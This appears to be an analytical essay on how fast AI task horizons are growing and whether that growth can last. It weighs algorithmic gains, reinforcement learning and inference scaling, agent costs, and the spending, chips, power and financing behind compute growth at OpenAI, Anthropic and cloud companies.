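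The causal evidence is much stronger for training compute than for experiment compute. The Llama and Qwen comparison shows that more training compute lengthens horizons, but Whitfill and colleagues rely on the ideas-production equation for the claim that algorithms improve in proportion to experiment compute.

Given *γ* and the growth rates of horizons and training compute, the model implies that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37. This estimate is plausible but very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold, and *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates from threefold to 60-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the split that corresponds to the 3.5-fold estimate, attributing 46% of horizon growth to algorithms and 54% to training compute.

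If compute growth halved but algorithms kept improving at their old pace, only the 54% of horizon growth that comes directly from compute would slow. Total horizon growth would fall by 27%, and a four-month doubling time would become five and a half months instead of eight. The two figures differ only because of the assumption about experiments.

There is some reason to expect a result nearer eight. Running fewer or smaller experiments should make new methods harder to find, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues. Many algorithmic improvements also help more in larger training runs, according to research that Fogelson and colleagues cite, so slower growth in the size of training runs would reduce the benefit of new algorithms even if researchers kept discovering them at the same rate.

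### Training runs and experiments need not grow together

The proportional rule uses total research compute, most of which goes to experiments and other development work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. Final training runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

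Whitfill and colleagues show that the rule is accurate if training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, or if each makes up about half of the total. They thought both conditions plausible, but a one-to-nine split between training and experiment compute does not meet the second. If training compute grew fivefold a year and experiment compute threefold, horizons would grow about 18% faster than an estimate based on total research compute.

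Training compute and spending on research compute have already moved in opposite directions. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, while its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Yet GPT-5's time horizon was more than twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when GPT-4.5 came out. Because training compute fell, the model of horizon growth has to attribute all of OpenAI's gain between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 to better algorithms.

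A company could also hide a slowdown for a while by moving compute from experiments to final training runs. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that this might let leading companies keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two, even as their total compute grew more slowly. If OpenAI raised the share of its compute used for final training runs from 10% to 50%, training compute would rise fivefold and the horizon would roughly double. It could do this only once, and cutting experiments by almost half would later reverse part of the gain.

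### The faster growth of 2026

Whitfill and colleagues fitted their model to a horizon that doubled about every seven months. METR's latest figure for the doubling time is 110 days, compared with 196 days for the older long-run trend, so the growth rate is about 1.8 times as high. If the proportional rule held with its old parameters, research compute would have had to grow nearly twelvefold a year instead of fourfold.

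The public figures don't suggest such a jump. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries* reports that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, about tripling each year. Gigawatts measure electrical power, so they don't capture improvements in chips, and the total includes compute used to serve users. But these complications are unlikely to hide a threefold change in the annual growth factor.

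Each doubling of compute now comes with more growth in horizons than it did when Whitfill and colleagues fitted their model. If *γ* is still 0.454 and training compute still grows fourfold a year, algorithms must become about 40 times as efficient each year for horizons to double every 110 days. If experiment compute also grows fourfold a year, *λ*/*β* would have to be about 2.7 instead of 0.95. Either *γ* has risen, or algorithms have improved much faster than the model would predict from the growth in experiment compute.

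The same problem affects calculations that use the older parameters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines the 46% algorithmic share with METR's 131-day doubling time for models since 2023. With that doubling time, the same *γ* and the same fourfold growth in training compute imply that algorithms account for about two-thirds of horizon growth rather than 46%.

The proportional rule could still hold with a larger constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would then still double the doubling time of time horizons, but from under four months rather than from seven. The rule would be unreliable if the extra growth came from improvements that depended little on the amount of compute, because those improvements could continue when compute growth slowed or run out even if it didn't.

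The forecast's dates are already outdated. If the horizon doubles every 110 days from the 12 hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it will pass 40 hours in August 2026 and one working month in spring 2027. Both dates fall before the slowdown in OpenAI's 2025 projection, so the slowdown could not delay either milestone. It could delay a one-month horizon at 80% success, though. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, which would reach a month in 2028 or 2029 at 110 to 160 days per doubling. The projected slowdown would begin to lengthen the doubling time around then.

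## Whether the faster growth since 2024 came from one-time gains

Around 2024, AI task horizons began to grow nearly twice as fast, although compute kept growing at about its old pace. One explanation is that developers began to use compute for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and for longer reasoning. Both used very little compute at first, so developers could scale them up quickly for a while without adding much to the total. If these uses explain the speed-up, it should fade once they take up a large share of the compute budget.

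### Reinforcement learning from a small base

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, a stage called pre-training. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model then attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. RL works well for code and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes.

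Suppose pre-training takes 100 units of compute and RL takes one, and RL then grows tenfold a year:

| Year | Pre-training | RL | RL's share | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 101 | – |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 9% | 110 | 1.1-fold |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 200 | 1.8-fold |
| 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 91% | 1,100 | 5.5-fold |

RL compute grows a hundredfold in the first two years, while total training compute less than doubles. A third tenfold increase, from 100 units to 1,000, would take 900 more units. A developer whose training compute grows fourfold a year would have 800 units in year 3, so RL compute could grow at most eightfold that year, even if pre-training got none. After that, RL compute could grow no faster than total training compute.

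Ord made this argument about real models in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). He estimated that RL compute had grown roughly a millionfold by October 2025 while total training costs had at most doubled. OpenAI's o3 used about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and GPT-5's results suggest another tenfold increase.

He also argued that RL turns compute into ability very inefficiently. On OpenAI's charts for AIME, a mathematics contest, raising the score from about 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute, the compute a model uses while working on a task, has the same effect. Other estimates equate a thousandfold increase in inference compute with a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute, about the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. From these figures, Ord concluded that another step of that size would take a millionfold increase in RL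 compute, which is out of reach once RL makes up half of training.

The millionfold figure is very rough. It is the product of uncertain exchange rates, and the one for RL comes mostly from a single mathematics contest. It is also based on RL methods as they were in 2025, and better practice problems or training methods could get more out of the same compute. The budget arithmetic is much more reliable because it doesn't depend on how efficient RL is.

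Developers rarely disclose how much of their training compute goes to RL. In July 2025, a chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4 suggested that RL compute had caught up with pre-training compute. That October, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had nearly reached that point. Little public evidence has appeared since, so outsiders can't tell when the companies with the leading models reach the stage where scaling up RL much further requires a large increase in total training compute. If they reached it around the end of 2025, the effect should have begun to appear in models released during 2026.

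### Longer reasoning and more attempts

RL also taught models to reason at length before answering. This lets a model notice when an approach fails and try another, but each extra token (a piece of text) adds to the cost of using the model.

Repeated attempts are the simplest case. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, its attempts are independent, and a program can recognise a correct answer, then the chance of solving the problem within *n* attempts is 1 − 0.8*ⁿ*. This gives 36% for two attempts, 59% for four and 83% for eight. Each doubling of the number of attempts also doubles the maximum cost, and adds about 20 percentage points until the success rate nears 100%. Agents gain less in practice, because repeated runs of the same task usually end the same way.

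These success rates lie close to a straight line when plotted against cost on a logarithmic axis, and so do the published results for reasoning models. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, published by the research organisation Forethought, therefore concludes that it is hard to tell from OpenAI's chart how far o1 improves on brute force. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also finds that performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens.

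Longer reasoning and second tries within a run lengthen a model's horizon, but starting over in a new run does not, because METR scores each run of a task separately. METR also checks that each model had enough tokens, so its chart shows what a model can do with a generous token budget.

To separate the two effects, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, 2025) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model that Ord assumed it was built on. Ord estimated how much better the newer model would do if its answers were no longer than the older model's, and attributed the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

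| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers, so it cost about 30 times as much per use. The comparison covers only one pair of models, tested on exam-style questions rather than agent tasks. The shares also don't show that RL contributed little, because without it the model could not have made good use of the extra tokens.

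### What an hour of AI work costs

Longer reasoning can speed up growth only temporarily if agents keep getting more expensive relative to the people they might replace. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord proposed tracking an agent's hourly cost, which is the cost of a task at its 50% horizon divided by the hours a person would need. If an agent's tasks get three times as long and cost three times as much, its hourly cost stays the same.

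Ord read these costs off a METR chart that plots each model's horizon against the money it may spend per task. Human engineers cost about $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that METR's trend depended partly on unsustainable spending. He warned that the OpenAI figures might be several times too high, because METR had estimated them from o1's prices.

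Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, responded in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that he would count spending more per task as inference scaling only if AI's cost rose relative to a human's for the same work, because only such a rise brings AI closer to being too expensive to use. If one model does one-hour tasks for $6 and its successor does eight-hour tasks for $48, the cost per task is eight times as high, but both models cost 5% of what an engineer would, so the increase doesn't count. He suspected that most of the progress in 2025 came without a rise in relative cost, though he made an exception for the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

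Ord's hourly cost already adjusts for task length, so he and Greenblatt largely agree on what to measure. They disagree about whether hourly cost has been rising, and Greenblatt's charts cannot settle that because he drew them with invented data.

METR's published run data mostly support Greenblatt. At market prices for tokens, successful runs near a model's 50% horizon cost about 3% of what a person would, and that share has not risen from one leading model to the next. Even if a success counts only when it costs less than 1/32 of the human price, horizons since 2024 have doubled about every three months. The prices are approximate and METR's software setup varied between models, but these errors would have to throw off the cost estimates severalfold to hide a clear upward trend in AI cost relative to human cost.

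Ord's method gives much higher costs because it uses a spending limit, not the amount spent. METR's fitted horizon depends on tasks of every length, so the limit must be high enough to pay for some successes on tasks much longer than the horizon. The median cost of GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours was $1.29, but its fitted horizon reaches one to two hours only with a limit of more than $10 per task.

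The speed-up therefore did not depend on using up agents' cost advantage over people. When an agent costs 3% as much as an engineer, a company can spend about 30 times as much per task before the two cost the same. Higher spending can still add growth, though with diminishing returns. The main remaining reason to think the boost is temporary is RL.

### The predicted slowdown

Greenblatt suggested in August 2025 that the year's faster growth might be a one-time gain from o3. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. At that pace, GPT-5's horizon of two hours and 17 minutes would have grown to about five hours by February 2026, or about seven and a half hours starting from METR's later, higher estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours that month, so his forecast was probably too low, but this is a single measurement and too uncertain to prove it.

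In early 2026 the essay *METR Time Horizons* argued more explicitly for a slowdown. Horizons were doubling about every 3.5 months, or growing tenfold a year, and the essay attributed much of this growth to RL. It argued that RL compute probably could not keep growing so fast for much more than another year. Its best guess was that horizon growth would slow in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time by 2027.

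Even then, the boost would have had a lasting effect. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven, horizons are about ten times as long as they would have been, equal to roughly two extra years of growth at the old pace. According to the essay, this progress was essentially free because compute costs had not grown any faster than before, which suggests that AI progress depends less on compute than people had thought.

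No slowdown was visible by November 2026, but the data up to then hardly test the prediction that growth would slow. Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 110 days, almost the same as the 3.5 months from which growth was predicted to slow. Suppose growth had slowed steadily through 2026 and was due to reach the seven-month pace in December. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models from January 2024 to November 2026 would then give a doubling time of about 110 days, compared with 107 days without a slowdown. The horizon in November would be only about 1.6 times as long without the slowdown as with it, and that difference is smaller than the error in the estimate for a single model.

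Growth in the 80% horizons looked more like a temporary boost, at least until early 2026. A commenter on the essay saw stagnation after GPT-4, rapid improvement as developers scaled up RL, and a return to the earlier slope after o3. The author replied that the 50% chart showed no such clear slowdown and wanted more data before calling it a trend. The apparent slowdown is weak evidence that the boost was fading, because a few failures on easy tasks can distort the 80% horizon.

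However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The comparison period covers most of the RL boom, so progress at Anthropic sped up when the essay expected it to slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

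Overall, the record to November counts somewhat against a slowdown in 2026, but says nothing yet about 2027.

The timing also casts doubt on RL as the cause. Ord dates the RL trend to late 2024, but according to *METR Time Horizons*, the Epoch Capabilities Index had already sped up early that year. Nobody can date a change in the slope of a noisy trend to within a few months, and part of that year's rise in horizons may come from METR's uneven scale. RL could still explain most of the growth since o1, but it probably doesn't fully explain the growth in 2024.

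### Telling a boost from a new pace

If the boost was temporary, the trend line will move up and then return to its old slope, rather than staying steep as it would after a lasting change. If horizons are back to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026, then by the end of 2027 they will be about a sixth as long as they would be if they doubled every 3.5 months. Errors in one or two measurements would not explain a gap that large.

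Growth could stay fast even if gains from RL fell below their early pace, because other improvements could make up the difference. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI systems doing research. OpenAI's models have also improved much faster at predicting held-out code since February 2026, which may be a sign of better pre-training.

A one-time gain from a single large model can also look like a lasting speedup. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's internal capability index with a one-time jump for Mythos, a larger family of models. This fitted the data quite well, but only if progress after the jump was also 1.63 times as fast as before. The jump would thus explain only part of the roughly twofold acceleration.

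Comparing models built on the same pre-trained base would isolate the effect of RL much better. If each tenfold increase in RL compute still lengthened the horizon by the same factor, but those increases were becoming less frequent, the budget would be limiting growth. If the factor itself were shrinking, RL would be having diminishing returns even before its cost became prohibitive. Companies could run this test with their own records, but outsiders mostly can't because, as Ord points out, public releases mix the gains from RL with every other improvement.

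## How long investment in compute can keep growing

Leading AI developers can probably keep their compute growing three- to fourfold a year through 2027, because suppliers are already building much of the capacity. Keeping up fourfold growth until 2030 would cost far more than OpenAI or Anthropic has planned for.

### What fourfold growth would cost

Suppose a developer's compute must grow fourfold a year, and each dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations as the year before. Spending must then grow by a factor of 4/1.4 (about 2.9) a year, or 67-fold over four years. If operations per dollar improved 1.6-fold a year, spending would still have to grow 39-fold over those four years.

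According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. The table compares the cost of fourfold growth from that starting point with OpenAI's revenue forecasts. The 2026 and 2027 forecasts come from *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), and the 2030 forecast comes from *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

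| Year | Compute spending needed | OpenAI's revenue forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $50 billion | $35 billion |
| 2027 | $143 billion | $105 billion |
| 2028 | $408 billion | – |
| 2029 | $1.2 trillion | – |
| 2030 | $3.3 trillion | $350 billion |

In 2030 a single company would be spending more than nine times its expected revenue and about a tenth of the annual output of the United States, which is a little over $30 trillion. Some of the $50 billion pays for serving users rather than research. Starting instead from the $32 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on training in 2026 lowers the 2030 figure to $2.1 trillion, which is still out of reach.

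OpenAI plans to spend far less than the $5.1 trillion that the path in the table costs. In a July presentation, according to Stan, it put its spending on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 at about $856 billion. If spending starts at $50 billion and grows at a steady rate, that total allows spending to grow about 1.65-fold a year and compute about 2.3-fold. In February OpenAI had given investors a figure of about $600 billion, which would have allowed spending to grow 1.45-fold a year. The two totals may not cover the same things, but even a 43% larger budget adds little to the annual growth rate.

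OpenAI's targets for electrical power also imply slower growth. In April it told investors that it aimed to have 30 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030, according to 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. It had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number in 2027. Epoch AI notes that reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027 would mean growing 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Getting from 12 to 30 gigawatts by the end of 2030 would take growth of only 1.4-fold a year.

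If the number of operations per watt also grows 1.4-fold a year, OpenAI's compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year in 2026 and 2027 and 1.9-fold a year after that. Under the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues, if annual compute growth dropped from fourfold to 1.9-fold, time horizons would take roughly twice as long to double. OpenAI may raise its targets again.

### Capital spending by the cloud companies

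AI developers rent much of their compute from larger companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the biggest builders of data centres, spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720 to $740 billion in all of 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January.

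None of the four companies has published a figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in total. That would be about 37% more than in 2026, a large increase in dollars but a much lower growth rate than this year's.

A single developer can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic have been doing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If a developer started with a tenth of all capacity and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, it would have more than half after four years and all of it about 16 months later. If the total only doubled each year, the developer would have all the capacity in less than three and a half years. Long before then, it would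 be bidding for chips against everyone else who wants to use AI.

The cloud companies are also running out of spare cash. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, fell to $62 billion in the 12 months to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that the largest cloud companies' capital spending would exceed their cash inflows by the end of 2026.

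Raising annual spending from $730 billion to $1 trillion takes another $270 billion, more than four times what the companies had left over. They can get it by earning more, using their reserves or borrowing. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan", and he expects its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He may well be right if spending grows at about that rate. But if the four companies' spending grew 2.9-fold a year, it would pass $2 trillion in 2027 and $6 trillion in 2028, and no plausible growth in cloud revenue would cover that.

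### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

The best reason to expect more investment is that customers are paying for what the existing data centres produce. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the revenue run rates (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI and Anthropic. The combined figure tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely even double their revenue in a year.

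Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. Its revenue rose to $17 billion from $11.6 billion in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. But $17 billion a quarter is $68 billion a year, barely more than the $65 billion run rate that Anthropic had reportedly reached by the end of July, so most of the quarter's growth may have come before August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to stronger competition from OpenAI and expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

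OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% in the same quarter, to $10 billion. Its run rates should be read with some caution, though. In October it reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

OpenAI expects its revenue to triple in 2027. Revenue would then need to grow only about 1.5-fold a year to reach $350 billion in 2030. If that forecast is right, growing OpenAI's compute spending 2.9-fold a year after 2027 would require outside investors to pay for nearly all of the increase.

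Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, or 58% of its revenue, up from 48% in the second. About half of that spending went to short-term contracts, which Anthropic says cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones. It plans to replace them with long-term capacity, so the rise may not last. In the first half of the year, it spent $8.945 billion on compute, or 55% of its $16.286 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

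So far, spending has grown faster than the 2.9-fold a year that fourfold annual growth in compute requires. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, and OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

Research compute may grow more slowly than the total, however, because serving more customers takes more compute. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving users, so research took about 60% of the total. If that share fell to 40% over two years while total compute grew fourfold a year, research compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year.

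### Share sales, loans and suppliers' credit

Anthropic has plenty of money for the next few years. Mowshowitz found in its filing that it had raised $141 billion before going public and still held $131 billion. On 17 November it planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which would have raised at most $64 billion, not counting extra shares for the underwriters. Dina reports that the sale raised more than $100 billion, during one of the worst weeks for technology shares since April 2025.

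Anthropic's old and new cash total roughly $230 billion. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the company has promised to spend about $448 billion by the end of 2030, mostly on infrastructure. Its cash would cover about half of that even if its operations earned nothing. The risk is that customers can leave much sooner than Anthropic can end its compute contracts, because it charges mostly by use and long-term contracts cover little of its revenue.

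Most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter came from outside its operations. Its operating loss, which includes computing costs, was only $567 million, so Rubio-Licht is wrong to blame the net loss largely on those costs. Mowshowitz attributes an even larger loss earlier in the year to an accounting effect. When Anthropic's share price rose, the company had to raise the recorded value of notes that investors could convert into shares.

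Suppliers and banks carry part of the cost too. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone are funding a new company that will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults. Arrangements like this let a developer use chips years before it could afford to buy them. Hutcheson wrote in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) that Anthropic's expansion suggested financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

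His conclusion fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Dina reports that it expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. It has struggled to complete an already reduced funding round of $20 billion, and borrowing is expensive because it has no credit rating from the major agencies. Since it needs $85 billion over two years, OpenAI may have to expand more slowly than it plans unless partners pay for more of the construction.

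### The fall in AI shares

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%, leaving it 11.9% below its October record (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 9.3% and its rival AMD lost 17.3%. AI shares fell around the world again on 20 November. On 4 December Nvidia lost another 7.36% as investors questioned whether AI revenue could cover the industry's infrastructure bills (EconoTimes, 2026, *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop*).

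Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) gives several causes for the fall in tech stocks. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and investors feared this would delay data centre construction. Interest rates had risen late in the summer, which made borrowing harder for smaller companies. Many investors also already doubted that AI would earn back its costs.

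Share prices can fall without any cut in spending. When one investor sells Nvidia shares to another at a lower price, Nvidia has as much money as before, and so do the companies that buy its chips. In Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026), Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies said investors were selling on fears that spending had peaked, despite a "lack of any compelling evidence as yet". CNA's *Why are AI stocks tumbling when demand is still booming?* (2026) describes how chip shares had already been falling in October while demand boomed and technology companies kept investing.

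Wood could hardly have had such evidence by then, though. The cloud companies described their plans for 2027 in late October, before the worst of the decline, and their next quarterly reports will be the first to show whether the decline changed those plans.

Lower share prices can still lead to less spending later. They matter most for the "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that raise money to buy chips and then rent them out. These companies can't order chips if lenders turn them away. In the month after 6 October, shares in both CoreWeave and Nebius fell by at least half, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record.

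A lower valuation alone would not hurt OpenAI much. To raise $20 billion, it would have to sell 1.6% of the company at its current asking price of $1.25 trillion, or 3.2% at half that price. It would have a bigger problem if investors refused to buy at all.

Shareholders might also push the cloud companies to spend less. On 14 September, Nvidia's shares fell more than 3%, while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent) rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, thought investors were distinguishing companies that need the spending to continue from those that could profit by cutting it. The pattern did not last, and all three cloud companies' shares fell by 2 to 4% on 5 November.

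The developers with the most cash could even gain from a shake-out. Wood expects that if Nvidia stops backing the neoclouds, the most speculative demand for compute will disappear and prices will fall for everyone else. There are already signs of this, as The Information was reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates when it published *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). If prices fall 20%, a developer gets 25% more compute for the same money, so the leading developers' compute could keep growing quickly for a time even as growth in the industry's total slowed.

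### Chips, memory, electricity and permits

Chip production limits how quickly investment in compute can grow. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, produced one to two million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that a $300 billion investment in compute might require tens or even hundreds of millions of chips. Newer chips are more powerful, so fewer are needed, but production on that scale would still require new factories.

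Chip companies expect to sell much more in the next two years. Broadcom expected in September that its AI revenue would double in each of the next two years, to $230 billion, according to another headline on the Wallstreetcn page by 龙. If each dollar also bought 1.4 times as many operations every year, the compute Broadcom sold would grow 2.8-fold a year. However, Broadcom is only one supplier and has an incentive to sound optimistic.

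AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to avoid idle time. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of it. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could be enough to run 33 million to 171 million agents based on frontier models at once. The fivefold range reflects how uncertain such estimates are. Training and experiments need the same memory, so a shortage would force developers to choose between serving customers and doing research.

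Electricity sets a harder limit. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 probably cover only the computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so its data centres draw more once cooling is included. If each year its compute grew fourfold and operations per watt improved 1.4-fold, OpenAI would need about 360 gigawatts by the end of 2030. The whole United States uses a little under 500 gigawatts on average. OpenAI's target is 30 gigawatts, which is a twelfth of what it would need and about the output of 30 large nuclear reactors.

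Construction delays are already affecting budgets. In October Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Microsoft had the money, so the cut isn't evidence that it wants less compute, but fewer chips will be running in 2026 as a result.

Building times vary widely. xAI built the first stage of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, to take four to five years. Because some sites take years to build, companies have already contracted for much of the capacity for the end of the decade. Meta, for example, has leased two sites in Texas and Louisiana but won't start paying for them until 2028 and 2029.

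Local opposition could delay sites that don't have permits yet. In the November elections, American voters backed limits on data centres. Reuters reports that analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the capacity the United States expects to add in 2028. If American capacity would otherwise double that year, losing 30% of the additions would reduce growth to 1.7-fold. That is a serious loss, but developers could make up part of it by building in other states or abroad.

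### The lead-time argument

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in compute would slow even without a crash or a shortage, because larger projects have longer lead times. A project's lead time is the time from the decision to start it until the resulting AI model is in use.

| What the developer must do | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
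| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Add equipment to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

From the top of the table to the bottom, investment grows about ten-thousandfold and lead time increases by four to five years, so each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year of lead time.

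Lead times matter because investors don't know how much revenue more compute will generate, so multiplying compute by a thousand in one step would mean risking trillions of dollars on a guess. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers did not take the figure seriously. Investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, then see how much revenue the new models bring in before deciding on the next one. Longer lead times therefore mean longer waits between these decisions.

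Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. That stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year, fast enough to reach $1 trillion around 2030. With longer lead times, it would reach $1 trillion around 2035, growing by an average of about 1.5-fold a year from 2025.

The five-year delay depends on investors waiting for results before they order more compute, and in 2026 they mostly didn't wait. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. Between October 2025 and early September 2026, Anthropic signed deals for at least 14.8 gigawatts that could cost $517 billion over about a decade, according to 龙. In December 2025, it had shown investors a much smaller plan, to spend $180 billion on rented servers by 2029.

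Longer lead times slow growth much less if companies order capacity years ahead. Orders growing 2.2-fold a year take about 2.9 years to grow tenfold. An order ten times larger takes one year longer to arrive, so delivered compute takes 3.9 years to grow tenfold, which is about 1.8-fold growth a year. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps, so the $1 trillion of compute would arrive about 1.8 years late instead of five.

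The data for 2026 show no slowdown yet. OpenAI's spending on compute roughly tripled, compared with the 2.2-fold growth Epoch AI had measured the year before, and Anthropic's grew faster still. But the slowdown was predicted for larger scales, and OpenAI has only just reached the scale at which projects take more than two years, according to Epoch AI's table. Its forecast for 2027 already has power capacity growing 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold. Epoch AI also said the effect might be smaller than its central estimate. With enough money and political will, companies can shorten lead times, for example by applying for permits before they have the funding.

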